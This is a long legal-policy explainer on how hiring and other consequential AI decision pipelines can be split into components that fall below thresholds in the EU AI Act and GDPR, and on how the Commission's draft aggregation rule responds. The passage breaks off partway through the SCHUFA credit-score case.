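# Splitting consequential AI decisions into unregulated subtasks to escape oversight

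## How a decision is divided into steps, and where the legal thresholds fall

Many laws on artificial intelligence apply only to systems that make, or strongly shape, a consequential decision, meaning one that materially affects a person's access to work, credit, housing, education, care or public benefits. These laws set a threshold, a test that a system must meet before any duties apply to it. Consequential decisions usually come from a decision pipeline, the sequence of tools and people that turns information about a person into an outcome. Each tool or step in that sequence is a component. Splitting is the division of a pipeline, whether deliberate or not, so that no component meets a threshold that the whole would meet.

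*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on AI governance, argues that a model that looks low-risk in isolation may produce high-risk outcomes as part of a larger pipeline. It also argues that a developer may split up or rebrand a high-risk system to stay under a threshold without making it much less harmful.

### One hiring process, whole and split

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants. Software parses their CVs, removes duplicates, scores each person for fit and shows the top 50 to a recruiter, who picks 10.

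This is a fairly standard design. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages: parsing, which extracts structured information from free-form documents; representation learning, which turns that information into a list of numbers; scoring; shortlisting; and a final decision by a human. The score is often a cosine similarity, which treats the numbers for a CV and the numbers for the job description as two arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge.

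Most unsuccessful applicants fail at the initial screening. In the hiring records behind *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), an average posting drew 233 applicants. About 36 passed the initial screening, 7 passed the first interview and 2 received an offer, so about 197 of the 231 applicants without an offer never reached an interview.

Now split the system. Four separate tools read each CV, and each attaches a label for one attribute: experience, skills, qualifications, job history. A fixed formula, which could live in a spreadsheet, gives points for each label and adds them up. The recruiter sees all 1,000 names, sorted by total. One applicant might come out like this:

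| Tool | Label | Points in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | two to five years | 20 of 40 |
| Skills | most of those listed | 20 of 30 |
| Qualifications | degree | 20 of 20 |
| Job history | several short stays | 0 of 10 |
| Total | | 60 of 100 |

If the fiftieth person on the list has 70 points and the recruiter has time for about fifty CVs, nobody opens the CV of this candidate, who has 60. A single scoring model with the same weights would have given her the same score and rank. If the whole system's score is a sum, s = p₁(t₁) + p₂(t₂) + p₃(t₃) + p₄(t₄), where each t is a label and each p is the points for it, then doing the addition in a spreadsheet instead of the model changes neither the totals nor the order of the 1,000 people. Many real models are not simple sums (experience may count for more in someone without a degree), and the split version only approximates those. An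 employer who wanted a closer match could add more labels.

None of the four tools scores anyone for the job. The spreadsheet does, in the ordinary sense, but it contains no AI. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* states that not every software application or automated decision-making system falls under the EU's AI Act. Whether a particular law still covers the arrangement depends on how that law defines what it regulates.

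The remaining difference is that the whole version hides 950 people, while the split version ranks them lower, where a diligent recruiter could still scroll to them. How often recruiters do so seems to depend on volume. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. It frequently saw signs that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates, according to the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*. The employers had volunteered to talk, and the ICO did not audit them. However, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on smaller applicant pools, in which people from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time. A sorted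 list may therefore be no more than advice when there are 40 applicants, but it probably works as a cut-off when there are 1,000.

### What thresholds are for, and what lies above them

Legal thresholds exist so that the law doesn't impose the same paperwork on a tool that books interview rooms as on one that ranks job applicants. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) describes the European approach as an attempt to make regulatory burden proportionate to risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds the aims of avoiding overregulation and promoting innovation.

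Some laws set the threshold at material influence on a decision, meaning an effect on its substance or outcome that is large enough for the law to count. Others exempt particular kinds of work, such as the EU AI Act, which has exemptions for preparatory tasks that precede an assessment (such as indexing files) and for narrow procedural tasks, which are limited clerical operations (such as detecting duplicate documents). In the hiring example, removing duplicates is plainly clerical. Labelling someone's job history as "several short stays" is much less so, though a vendor might describe it as clerical too.

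A system that crosses a legal threshold must meet many requirements. For high-risk systems under the EU Act, Punzi and colleagues list risk management, data quality measures, technical documentation, record-keeping, information that lets the user interpret the output, human oversight, and safeguards for accuracy and security. The person affected by the decision gains a right to a meaningful explanation. UK employers that make solely automated decisions must tell candidates they do so, and must let them contest the result and request a human review, according to the law firm Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no*. New York City's hiring law requires a yearly independent bias audit, a published summary of the results and at least ten business days' notice to candidates, according to FairNow's *Bias Audit for Ashby's Criteria Evaluation Model* (2024), an auditor's report on a commercial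 screening tool.

AI systems that fall below the legal threshold can be subject to almost no duties. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Act only encourages codes of conduct and voluntary compliance with the high-risk rules for systems in its lowest tier. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. The Act's heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Firms therefore have a financial reason to stay outside the rules legally, which avoids the compliance costs without risking the fines.

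The firm also partly determines where the legal threshold falls. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* points out that the Act's criteria are often abstract, and that it leaves part of the risk assessment to the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, or to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Either one must decide what the system includes before classifying it. The appliedAI Institute gives the example of a human-resources platform made of four applications from several suppliers. It classes the CV screener and the video-interview analyser as high-risk, and puts the note-drafting assistant and the dashboard of candidate feedback under lighter rules. Yet the platform as a whole serves one purpose, recruitment. An employer that defines the system too broadly ends up applying high-risk requirements to a feedback dashboard, but may overlook a component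 that matters if it defines the system too narrowly.

### Splitting by task, by organisation and by human approval

The four-label system splits the decision by task, and roughly similar products are already on sale. Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review*, a help page for its recruiting platform, describes an AI that marks each CV as meeting or not meeting each of the employer's written criteria, or as undecided. The recruiter can then add a column showing the percentage of criteria met, sort by it, filter the list and act on candidates in bulk. Employers can also show candidates a notice and offer them an opt-out. A competing product, Pinpoint's *AI Criteria Checklist*, scores each candidate by the number of criteria met. Pinpoint advertises the score as a way to "sort and prioritize candidates". It also labels the product "Not for candidate ranking", on the ground that it measures people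 against the role and not against one another, but a list sorted by score is still a ranking.

Each step of a decision can pass a bias test that the whole process would fail. When FairNow audited Ashby's model in August 2024, the product did not combine its results into a score per applicant, so FairNow tested for bias one criterion at a time. Across more than 120,000 such results, women met a criterion 65.7% of the time and men 69.8%. The ratio is 94%, above the 80% that auditors use as a warning line. But if an employer reads only the CVs that meet all four of its criteria, and meeting one criterion doesn't make an applicant more or less likely to meet another, then 18.6% of women and 23.7% of men get through, and the ratio falls to 78%. This is a hypothetical calculation, not a finding about Ashby's customers, and the ratio would be closer to 94% if the same people tended to meet all the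 criteria.

In *Key findings*, the ICO takes the view that a yes/no screening question, such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK, produces no "decision" because the software applies a static rule without evaluating anything. The fixed formula in the split example is also a static rule, but it adds up the results of an evaluation, so the ICO's reasoning does not obviously carry over. The ICO treats a suitability score as profiling, the legal term for automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. It is less clear whether a label for one attribute also counts as profiling.

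When a decision is split by organisation, one firm does the scoring and another makes the decision. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose clients sent applicants to play online games. The vendor's models scored each person's play between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". Employers then chose whom to interview. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, with an average of 2,404 applications per position. On average the models did not recommend 41.8% of applicants, and hiring managers were unlikely to consider those people further, even though the vendor only made recommendations.

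Vendors tend to place responsibility on the customer. The campaign group Privacy International tested two platforms for *Humanless Resources?*. One of them, Talenteria, gave ten copies of the same CV, sent to ten identical legal vacancies, scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. The testers later set the software to file anyone scoring below 6 under "Reject", but it did so erratically. Talenteria has since changed its models and added a way for recruiters to override scores. In its reply, the company said that its product is not meant to be the sole basis for rejecting anyone and that employers remain responsible for their decisions.

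The more parties are involved in a decision, the harder it is to say who made it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, traces seven stages from vacancy to hire. The employer sets the requirements, an agency analyst picks search keywords, a platform ranks the profiles using logic the agency cannot see, the analyst draws up a shortlist, and the employer interviews candidates. The analysts keep no record of why they left a person out, so no one can reconstruct why that person never reached an interview. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) makes a similar point about commercial hiring software, where dependencies between suppliers spread responsibility in ways that let discriminatory patterns persist.

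An employer can also leave the software undivided and have a person act on its output. This is nominal human review if the person does not examine the case. Most employers in the ICO's exercise believed that their tools only supported decisions, because a manager made the selection. The ICO describes a manager who sees each candidate marked red, amber or green, concentrates on the greens, reviews some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. It concludes that the red candidates' rejections were solely automated, although a human clicked the button.

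So one hiring round can contain human decisions about some people and automated decisions about the rest. In the running example, the recruiter may weigh the top 50 applicants carefully, but that does not help the other 950. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) identified this pattern in data protection law, where human input can look adequate overall even though some people receive none. The paper adds that automation early in a pipeline can rule out outcomes before a human is involved. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the paper for Jotwell, thought that the law's focus on the final decision in the chain was perhaps the most significant difficulty it raises, since the earlier steps determine the last person's options.

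### Modular design and avoidance

Engineers divide systems into parts for good reasons unrelated to law. Parsing a document and comparing it with a job description are different problems, and a team can test or replace one component without disturbing the others. Separate criteria can also be fairer to applicants than a single score. Ashby advises employers to limit each criterion to one skill and word it so that any reader would reach the same conclusion. Pinpoint gives a plain-language reason for each result. A recruiter who sees that a candidate failed on "has used Salesforce" can check the CV and disagree, which is difficult when the system shows only a 28% match.

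Splitting a decision to avoid regulation differs from other splitting in its purpose. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Conduct counts as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent and makes economic sense for the firm. Their examples include putting a human "veneer" or a layer of traditional rule-based software over an AI system, which might take the system outside the legal definition of AI. The fixed formula in the split example would serve as such a software layer.

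Two employers could have identical four-label systems for different reasons. One might have chosen the design years ago because the parts were cheap and easy to check. The other might have had a single scoring model that worked well, then split it up on a lawyer's advice a month before a new law took effect. An auditor who inspected the software would find the same tools, formula and sorted list in both places. The difference would show only in the timing and in the employers' emails, which outsiders rarely see.

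There is little evidence so far that companies split decisions deliberately to avoid regulation. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the EU Act, but this may be because it is early. CERRE puts the deadline for complying with the high-risk rules in late 2027 or 2028. The ICO's findings suggest mistakes rather than intent, since employers had left out the legal safeguards because they did not think they were making automated decisions. A rule that required proof of bad motive would not protect candidates whose employer was honestly mistaken. The alternative is an aggregation rule, which judges several components or steps as one, whatever the reason for dividing them. According to a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, the European Commission's draft guidelines take this approach to components that jointly influence a decision.

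## The EU AI Act: exempt preparatory tasks and the draft rule on split systems

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on high-risk AI systems, but it exempts a system on the high-risk list if the provider can show that it does only minor work. Splitting could exploit this exemption, since a pipeline cut into small enough pieces may consist entirely of minor work. In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed an aggregation rule to prevent this in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The rule is fairly strict as written, but it isn't binding and doesn't settle who must comply when an employer combines tools from several vendors.

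### How the Act classifies a system

A system can be high-risk under either of two provisions. Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include most of those that shape consequential decisions. Annex III names particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Article 6(2) doesn't cover an unlisted use, even if it falls within one of these areas.

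The list includes recruitment systems meant to analyse and filter job applications or to evaluate candidates. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example. In the running example, the single scoring model and the four labelling tools therefore all start out on the list if their vendors sell them for reading job applications.

That proviso matters because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider has in mind, as shown by its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider must work out the classification before putting the system on the market.

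Article 6(3), which the Commission calls a filter, takes a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Act names four kinds of work that qualify, and a system needs to fit only one. The table gives the Commission's draft examples.

| Exempt work | Example that could qualify | Example that would not |
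|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking material, or marking it "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished document | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
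| Preparatory task | Supplying the legal provisions relevant to a case | Recommending an outcome or evaluating the case |

One bar overrides all four exemptions. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is narrow or preparatory.

The provider applies all of these tests itself, and no authority has to approve the result in advance. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before the system goes on the market. Under the draft, this documentation should cover the system's purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exemption the provider claims and why it applies, and why the system does not profile anyone. Article 49(2) also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database. The provider and the deployer are then exempt from all the high-risk duties.

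### Where the exemptions came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such exemptions, and any system meant for a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. Critics in industry and in some national governments thought the list would cover trivial tools. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a text that exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 classed a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. A provider who thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would then have had three months to object.

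The final negotiations produced the current list of four exemptions and the bar on exempting systems that profile people. They also replaced the notification procedure with self-assessment.

More than 115 civil society organisations had warned against this in a joint statement in September 2023, calling the proposed changes a dangerous loophole. Their main objection was that a company would judge for itself whether the law applied to its product. They wanted the Commission's original approach back and didn't get it, although the profiling bar and the public register partly address their concern.

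The 2023 statement was about self-classification in general, not splitting. But self-classification makes splitting easier, because a provider who sells a CV parser, a labeller and a sorting tool can choose whether to assess them together or separately.

### Sorting a file and judging it

The Commission's main example of a narrow procedural task comes from a visa office, where an AI system scans each visa file, converts the documents to text, sorts them into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. That system could be exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it ranked the documents in a way that evaluates them, hid any of them, labelled some as more useful than others, suggested next steps or commented on credibility. A tool that spots incomplete forms so the office can send them back could also be exempt.

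The distinction between arranging a file and judging its contents applies fairly well to hiring. Removing duplicate CVs is arranging, while hiding 950 of 1,000 applicants or scoring each of them is judging. The European Commission also wants the exemptions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

Some clerical tasks can still cause serious harm. If a duplicate detector wrongly merges two applicants who share a name, one of them drops out of the process without anyone having evaluated her. Under the draft, a system that fits one of the four exemptions may count as low-risk "despite the fact that certain risks might remain", and the provider doesn't have to assess those risks separately. The main safeguard is that the Commission reads each exemption in light of the general requirement that the system must not materially influence the outcome.

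Preparatory tasks are harder to define. The Act's preamble gives indexing, searching, processing and linking as examples, and "processing" could describe nearly anything a computer does. The Commission narrows the category by requiring the task to produce a general input, such as a reference to the relevant law, rather than a recommendation or an evaluation of the particular case. In the Commission's view, whether a task is preparatory depends on its role in the process and its "proximity to the final human decision".

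The proximity test seems to be a mistake, at least for hiring. Most rejections happen at the initial screening, the step furthest from the final decision, as the records behind *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* showed. A provider could argue that its screening tool is preparatory because two rounds of interviews follow it. The Commission could answer that a tool's role matters as well as its distance from the final decision, and that for a rejected applicant the screening was the final decision. That answer is right, but it would be better to include it in the guidelines.

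The exemptions for improving human work and for detecting patterns are less useful to someone who wants to split a pipeline, because both require a person to have finished the work first. An AI that polishes a recruiter's written reasons for a rejection could qualify, but one that reads the CVs before the recruiter does could not. For pattern detection, the draft also bars anyone from replacing the original human assessment without a proper review that re-examines the factors the first assessor considered.

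### Adding a human does not help

Leaving final approval to a human has little effect under the AI Act. According to the European Commission, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether the system falls under Annex III. An AI that ranks job applicants is a recruitment system even if a manager has to approve its rankings. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if that oversight also removed them from the high-risk class.

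Human involvement can matter later as evidence about the task. If a recruiter reads every CV in full and the AI only corrects the formatting of her notes, her role helps show that the tool merely improves finished work. But the Commission adds that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement.

This makes the AI Act stricter than the UK data protection rules on solely automated decisions, where the ICO had to establish whether managers really looked at the candidates marked red. A regulator applying Annex III would only have to ask what the provider meant the software to do.

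### What the profiling bar catches

The bar on exempting systems that profile people may do more against splitting than the aggregation rule, because it is in the Act itself and applies to each component separately. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. AI always counts as automated processing and a CV is full of personal data, so the dispute is about whether a component evaluates the person. The European Commission says evaluation must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement, of aspects such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. A simple classification by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling; it depends on the purpose.

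The four labels in the hiring example come out differently:

- **Qualifications** ("degree") restates a fact in the CV and probably isn't profiling.
- **Experience** ("two to five years") involves some arithmetic on dates, but it is also close to a plain fact.
- **Skills** ("most of those listed") compares the applicant with the job's requirements, which looks like an assessment of her ability to do it.
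- **Job history** ("several short stays") could pass as a description, but employers want that label because they think it predicts whether someone will leave. The formula gives it no points out of 10, which makes the purpose fairly obvious.

On this reading, the skills and job history tools are high-risk on their own, regardless of who sold them, what else the employer connected them to or whether a human made the final choice. A vendor might reply that its tool only reports the pattern of dates and that the customer draws the conclusion. The draft ties profiling to the purpose of the classification, so whether the tool counts as profiling would probably depend on the vendor's sales materials.

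The bar on exempting systems that profile people also protects people other than applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find recruitment decisions that depart from past patterns, and the system evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews. The pattern-detection exemption might otherwise cover this system, but it remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

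To get around the bar, a firm would have to split the pipeline more finely. Suppose the job history tool stops writing "several short stays" and only copies out start and end dates. The applicant's three jobs lasted 11, 14 and 17 months. The employer's spreadsheet calculates the average, 14 months, and gives no points for an average below 18. She still has 60 points out of 100, and her CV still goes unread. The spreadsheet now does the evaluation, while the AI only turns unstructured text into structured data, which the Act's preamble gives as an example of a narrow procedural task.

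### The draft rule on split systems

Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission treats several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a larger one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. If the combination serves a use listed in Annex III, it is high-risk, and modules that would be exempt by themselves lose their exemption. The Commission says it wants to prevent firms from circumventing the rules through system design, but motive is not part of the test, so the rule would also apply to systems divided for other reasons. The step-transaction doctrine in tax law similarly treats separate steps as one.

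The rule extends to agentic AI, in which AI programs plan and carry out linked actions with little human direction. A recruitment agent might call one program to read CVs, another to search for candidates' public work and a third to draft a shortlist. The Commission would classify them together if they jointly served a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 repeats the rule more loosely and could be read to deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system, even one with no high-risk purpose. The looser wording is probably a drafting error, since paragraph 75 limits the rule to components that jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

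As an exception, paragraph 76 of the draft allows a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system to stay exempt if it is "genuinely separable" from that system and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. The draft does not define "genuinely separable".

A tool that books interview rooms clearly keeps its exemption, since the employer could replace it with a paper diary without changing any applicant's prospects. A CV parser is a harder case. It is technically separable, because the employer could easily swap it for a competitor's product, but every later step depends on its output. If it garbles two-column CVs, those applicants get low scores. On a literal reading, the parser feeds the decision and so loses its exemption, even though the preamble gives converting text into structured data as an example of exempt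 work. The most likely way to reconcile the two is to exempt a parser when people read its output, but not when a scoring system uses it. The final guidelines could usefully state this.

### How much weight the draft carries

The European Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines should still influence how national regulators classify systems, according to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), considers them the most detailed material the Commission has published on the subject.

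They also appear to be unfinished, with no sign of a final version as of early December 2026. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), and took comments until 23 June. A memo by the law firm Paul Weiss on the amendments of 24 July still refers to the guidelines as a draft. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the main developments in implementing the Act as of 24 November, but not the adoption of the guidelines.

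A vendor could make a respectable argument against paragraph 75 in court. Article 6(3) exempts an AI system that performs a narrow procedural task. The legislators wrote an exception to this exemption for profiling, but not for systems that work together. On this view, the Commission is using guidelines to take away an exemption that the law grants.

The reply is that the Act doesn't define where one AI system ends and the next begins, so the boundary has to be drawn somehow, and drawing it by purpose fits a law built around intended purpose. Courts also tend to read exceptions narrowly. The Commission probably has the stronger argument where a single vendor sells the parts as a package, but its case is weaker where the parts come from firms that have never dealt with one another. The Act also lets the Commission amend the exemptions through binding delegated acts, which could give its position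 a firmer legal basis.

### When the employer joins the parts

The aggregation rule relies on a "combined intended purpose", and the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. If four vendors each sell one labelling tool and an employer connects them, no vendor intended the combination.

The draft limits a vendor's ability to avoid the high-risk rules by describing its product narrowly. According to the European Commission, a disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's other marketing promotes the excluded use. Pinpoint's "Not for candidate ranking" label looks vulnerable because of how the company advertises the product. A general tool marketed for all kinds of work also counts as intended for high-risk uses unless the vendor consistently excludes them. A firm that sells an all-purpose document labeller must therefore either comply with the high-risk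 rules or consistently exclude recruitment in its materials.

If the vendor has excluded recruitment and an employer uses the labeller on CVs anyway, the employer takes over the provider's duties under Article 25. A deployer becomes a provider under that article if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or, as here, changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

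Article 25 fits less well when the vendors designed their tools for recruitment, because the employer then uses all four as intended and changes no tool's purpose. The employer has arguably built a new system from them and put it into service, which would make it a provider in the ordinary sense. The Commission would probably take this view, since it treats the combination as one system, but this isn't in the draft. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and may address the point there.

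If the employer is the provider, it must document how the combined system works, manage its risks and show that it is accurate. It can hardly do this alone, because it knows little about the models inside the four tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is meant to help. It rewrote two parts of Article 25 and made violations of either part punishable by fines under the Act.

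Under Article 25(2), a vendor whose product someone else has turned into a high-risk system must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain the product's known limitations and failures, and provide targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the vendor has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk system. One sentence in a contract may be enough to meet that condition, and vendors have a strong incentive to include it.

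Article 25(4) has no such opt-out. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. The only exception is for components, other than general-purpose AI models, that a supplier offers to the public under a free and open-source licence. On its face, the article would oblige the four vendors to cooperate with the employer. But a vendor may not know that its tool has become part of a high-risk system, and an employer that thinks it has only bought four clerical tools won't ask for an agreement.

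This outcome is a little perverse, because the Act places the heaviest duties on the employer, which is the least able to carry them out and may not realise that it has become a provider.

### Whether a fixed formula counts as AI

In the most finely divided version of the split, AI extracts the facts and a spreadsheet evaluates them. The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. A formula that adds four numbers involves no inference, so the spreadsheet by itself is almost certainly not an AI system.

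The Act can still cover systems built on hand-written rules. The Digital Omnibus added a list of AI types for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and it includes expert systems and other symbolic AI, which reason from rules and facts that people have written down. The list has a technical purpose and doesn't change the definition, but given what it includes, it would be difficult to argue that a system is exempt just because people wrote its rules. The question is whether the software reasons its way to an output or only carries out a calculation.

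This hardly matters for the original four-label system. Paragraph 75 requires that several AI systems jointly influence a decision, and the four labelling tools do so even if a spreadsheet or a clerk adds up their results.

It matters more if a single AI tool extracts all the facts. Then there are no "several AI systems" to combine, and the only AI system does exempt work. Data protection law would still treat the spreadsheet as profiling, because its definition covers any automated processing. The bar in Article 6(3), however, applies only to AI systems that profile, and the firm has moved the profiling into the spreadsheet, the one component that the Act doesn't regulate.

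A regulator could argue that the extractor and the spreadsheet are one system. Nearly every AI product consists mostly of ordinary code, and nobody thinks a scoring model escapes the Act because conventional software displays the score. Together, the two parts infer from a CV where a person should rank. This argument seems right if one vendor sells both parts together. It is much less certain if the employer wrote its own formula, and neither the Act nor the draft settles that case.

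There is also a case for not regulating this last arrangement. An employer could ask applicants to type their employment dates into a web form and then apply the same formula without using AI. The Act has never covered that, and the applicant with 60 points would be no better off. If the harm comes from crude formulas that reject applications no one has read, a law about AI is poorly suited to preventing it. Data protection law may be better suited because it applies to automated decisions of any kind, and in the SCHUFA case the EU's highest court treated a credit score as the decision itself.

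### Objections about cost

Businesses have complained mainly about cost and uncertainty, and in 2026 the legislators accepted part of the complaint. In the Digital Omnibus, they acknowledged that the burden of complying was "heavier than expected" and blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The standards are supposed to set out in practical terms what the high-risk rules require of firms. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

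An aggregation rule makes this problem worse in one respect. A company that sells a text scanner could find its product is part of a high-risk system because of what a customer connected to it. It might then refuse to sell to employers, or charge them more. The rule also removes one legal advantage of modular design. A firm that builds four simple tools, each of which a recruiter can check, ends up in the same class as a firm with one opaque model.

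The Commission's general reply is that the high-risk class is limited and doesn't amount to a ban. Systems in that class may stay on the market if they meet the requirements, and most AI systems in the eight areas are not on the list. Paragraph 76 also keeps the text scanner out of the high-risk class if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed the decision. If it does feed the decision, its seller becomes a supplier under Article 25(4), which must share information but need not take on all of a provider's duties.

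These answers are good in principle but do less to resolve vendors' uncertainty. A small vendor can't plan around "genuinely separable" until someone explains what it means. The complaint about modular design is less persuasive, since the duties exist because of the system's effect on applicants, which is the same in both designs. A modular system should also be cheaper to document and test.

### Registration and penalties

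In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed that providers no longer have to register exempted systems. A provider would still have had to write down its reasons for claiming an exemption, but nobody outside would have known about the claim unless an authority asked.

The final regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, keeps the registration duty. The European Union calls it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and only shortens the form. Articles 6(3), 6(4), 49(2) and 80 stay as they were. The change is in Annex VIII, section B, which sets out what a provider must enter in the database:

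| Information in the register | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|
| Provider's name and contact details | Kept |
| System's trade name | Kept |
| Intended purpose | Kept |
| Exemption relied on | Kept |
| Short summary of the reasons | Deleted |
| Whether the system is on the market or in service | Kept |
| Member states where it is available | Deleted |

The public will therefore be able to see that a vendor considers its CV tool a narrow procedural task, but not its reasons. National authorities can still request the full assessment.

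The register is better than nothing, but it is poorly suited to finding split systems because it lists products one at a time. Four labelling tools from four vendors would appear as four separate entries, each with a plausible description of a modest task, and the form has no field for what a tool connects to. The employer who combines them has no entry, because it thinks the tools are exempt and so has nothing to register. The European Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. An employer who did so would learn that a vendor had claimed an exemption, but a regulator could not learn from the database what the employer then built.

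Article 80 lets national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale, examine a system if they suspect its provider has wrongly exempted it from the high-risk rules. They can order the provider to make the system comply with those rules and to take corrective action. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to circumvent the rules. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of a high-risk provider's duties, which is less than half the maximum for prohibited practices.

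Motive affects only the penalty. A firm that split its system by honest mistake gets an order to comply, while one that did so deliberately can also be fined. This is sensible because applicants get the same protection in both cases. But intent is hard to prove, and a firm that expects only an order to comply may decide that splitting is worth trying.

### The new dates

The AI Act's high-risk rules for Annex III, including the exemptions in Article 6(3), do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027.

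The delay matters for splitting because the high-risk duties don't apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble of the EU regulation, one unit lawfully sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Older systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but those sold to private employers have no deadline.

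It would therefore be simpler for a vendor to put a whole CV-scoring model on the market in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged than to split it. Splitting the model later might even trigger all the duties at once, since turning one model into four tools could well be a significant change of design. An employer who joined four older tools in 2028 would run a similar risk if regulators treated the combination as a new system.

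How long the older-system rule protects firms in practice depends on how often vendors have to change their products. A scoring model built on a 2027 language model will look dated within a year or two, and replacing the language model may or may not count as a significant change. The exemptions will matter again for firms that can't keep their designs unchanged.

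## SCHUFA: a credit score treated as the decision itself

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a rule on automated decisions that applies whether or not the software counts as AI. The rule covers only decisions made without a human, so a firm can try to avoid it by having a computer prepare the decision and a person, or another company, announce it. In December 2023 the EU's highest court partly closed this loophole in a case about a German credit score.

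### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". The right applies only when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without human intervention.

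In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treats the article as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains. A company may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Other articles entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

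The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR makes the article easy to avoid. *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) explains that several commentators concluded a firm could stay outside it by giving a human some discretion over the final decision. However, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* notes that a process can still be solely automated when a person types in the data and the system does the rest.

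### The lender, the agency and the missing explanation

SCHUFA is a private company that tells German businesses how likely a consumer is to pay. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts what that person will do from how the group has behaved. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman called OQ in the court papers, the lender refused her a loan.

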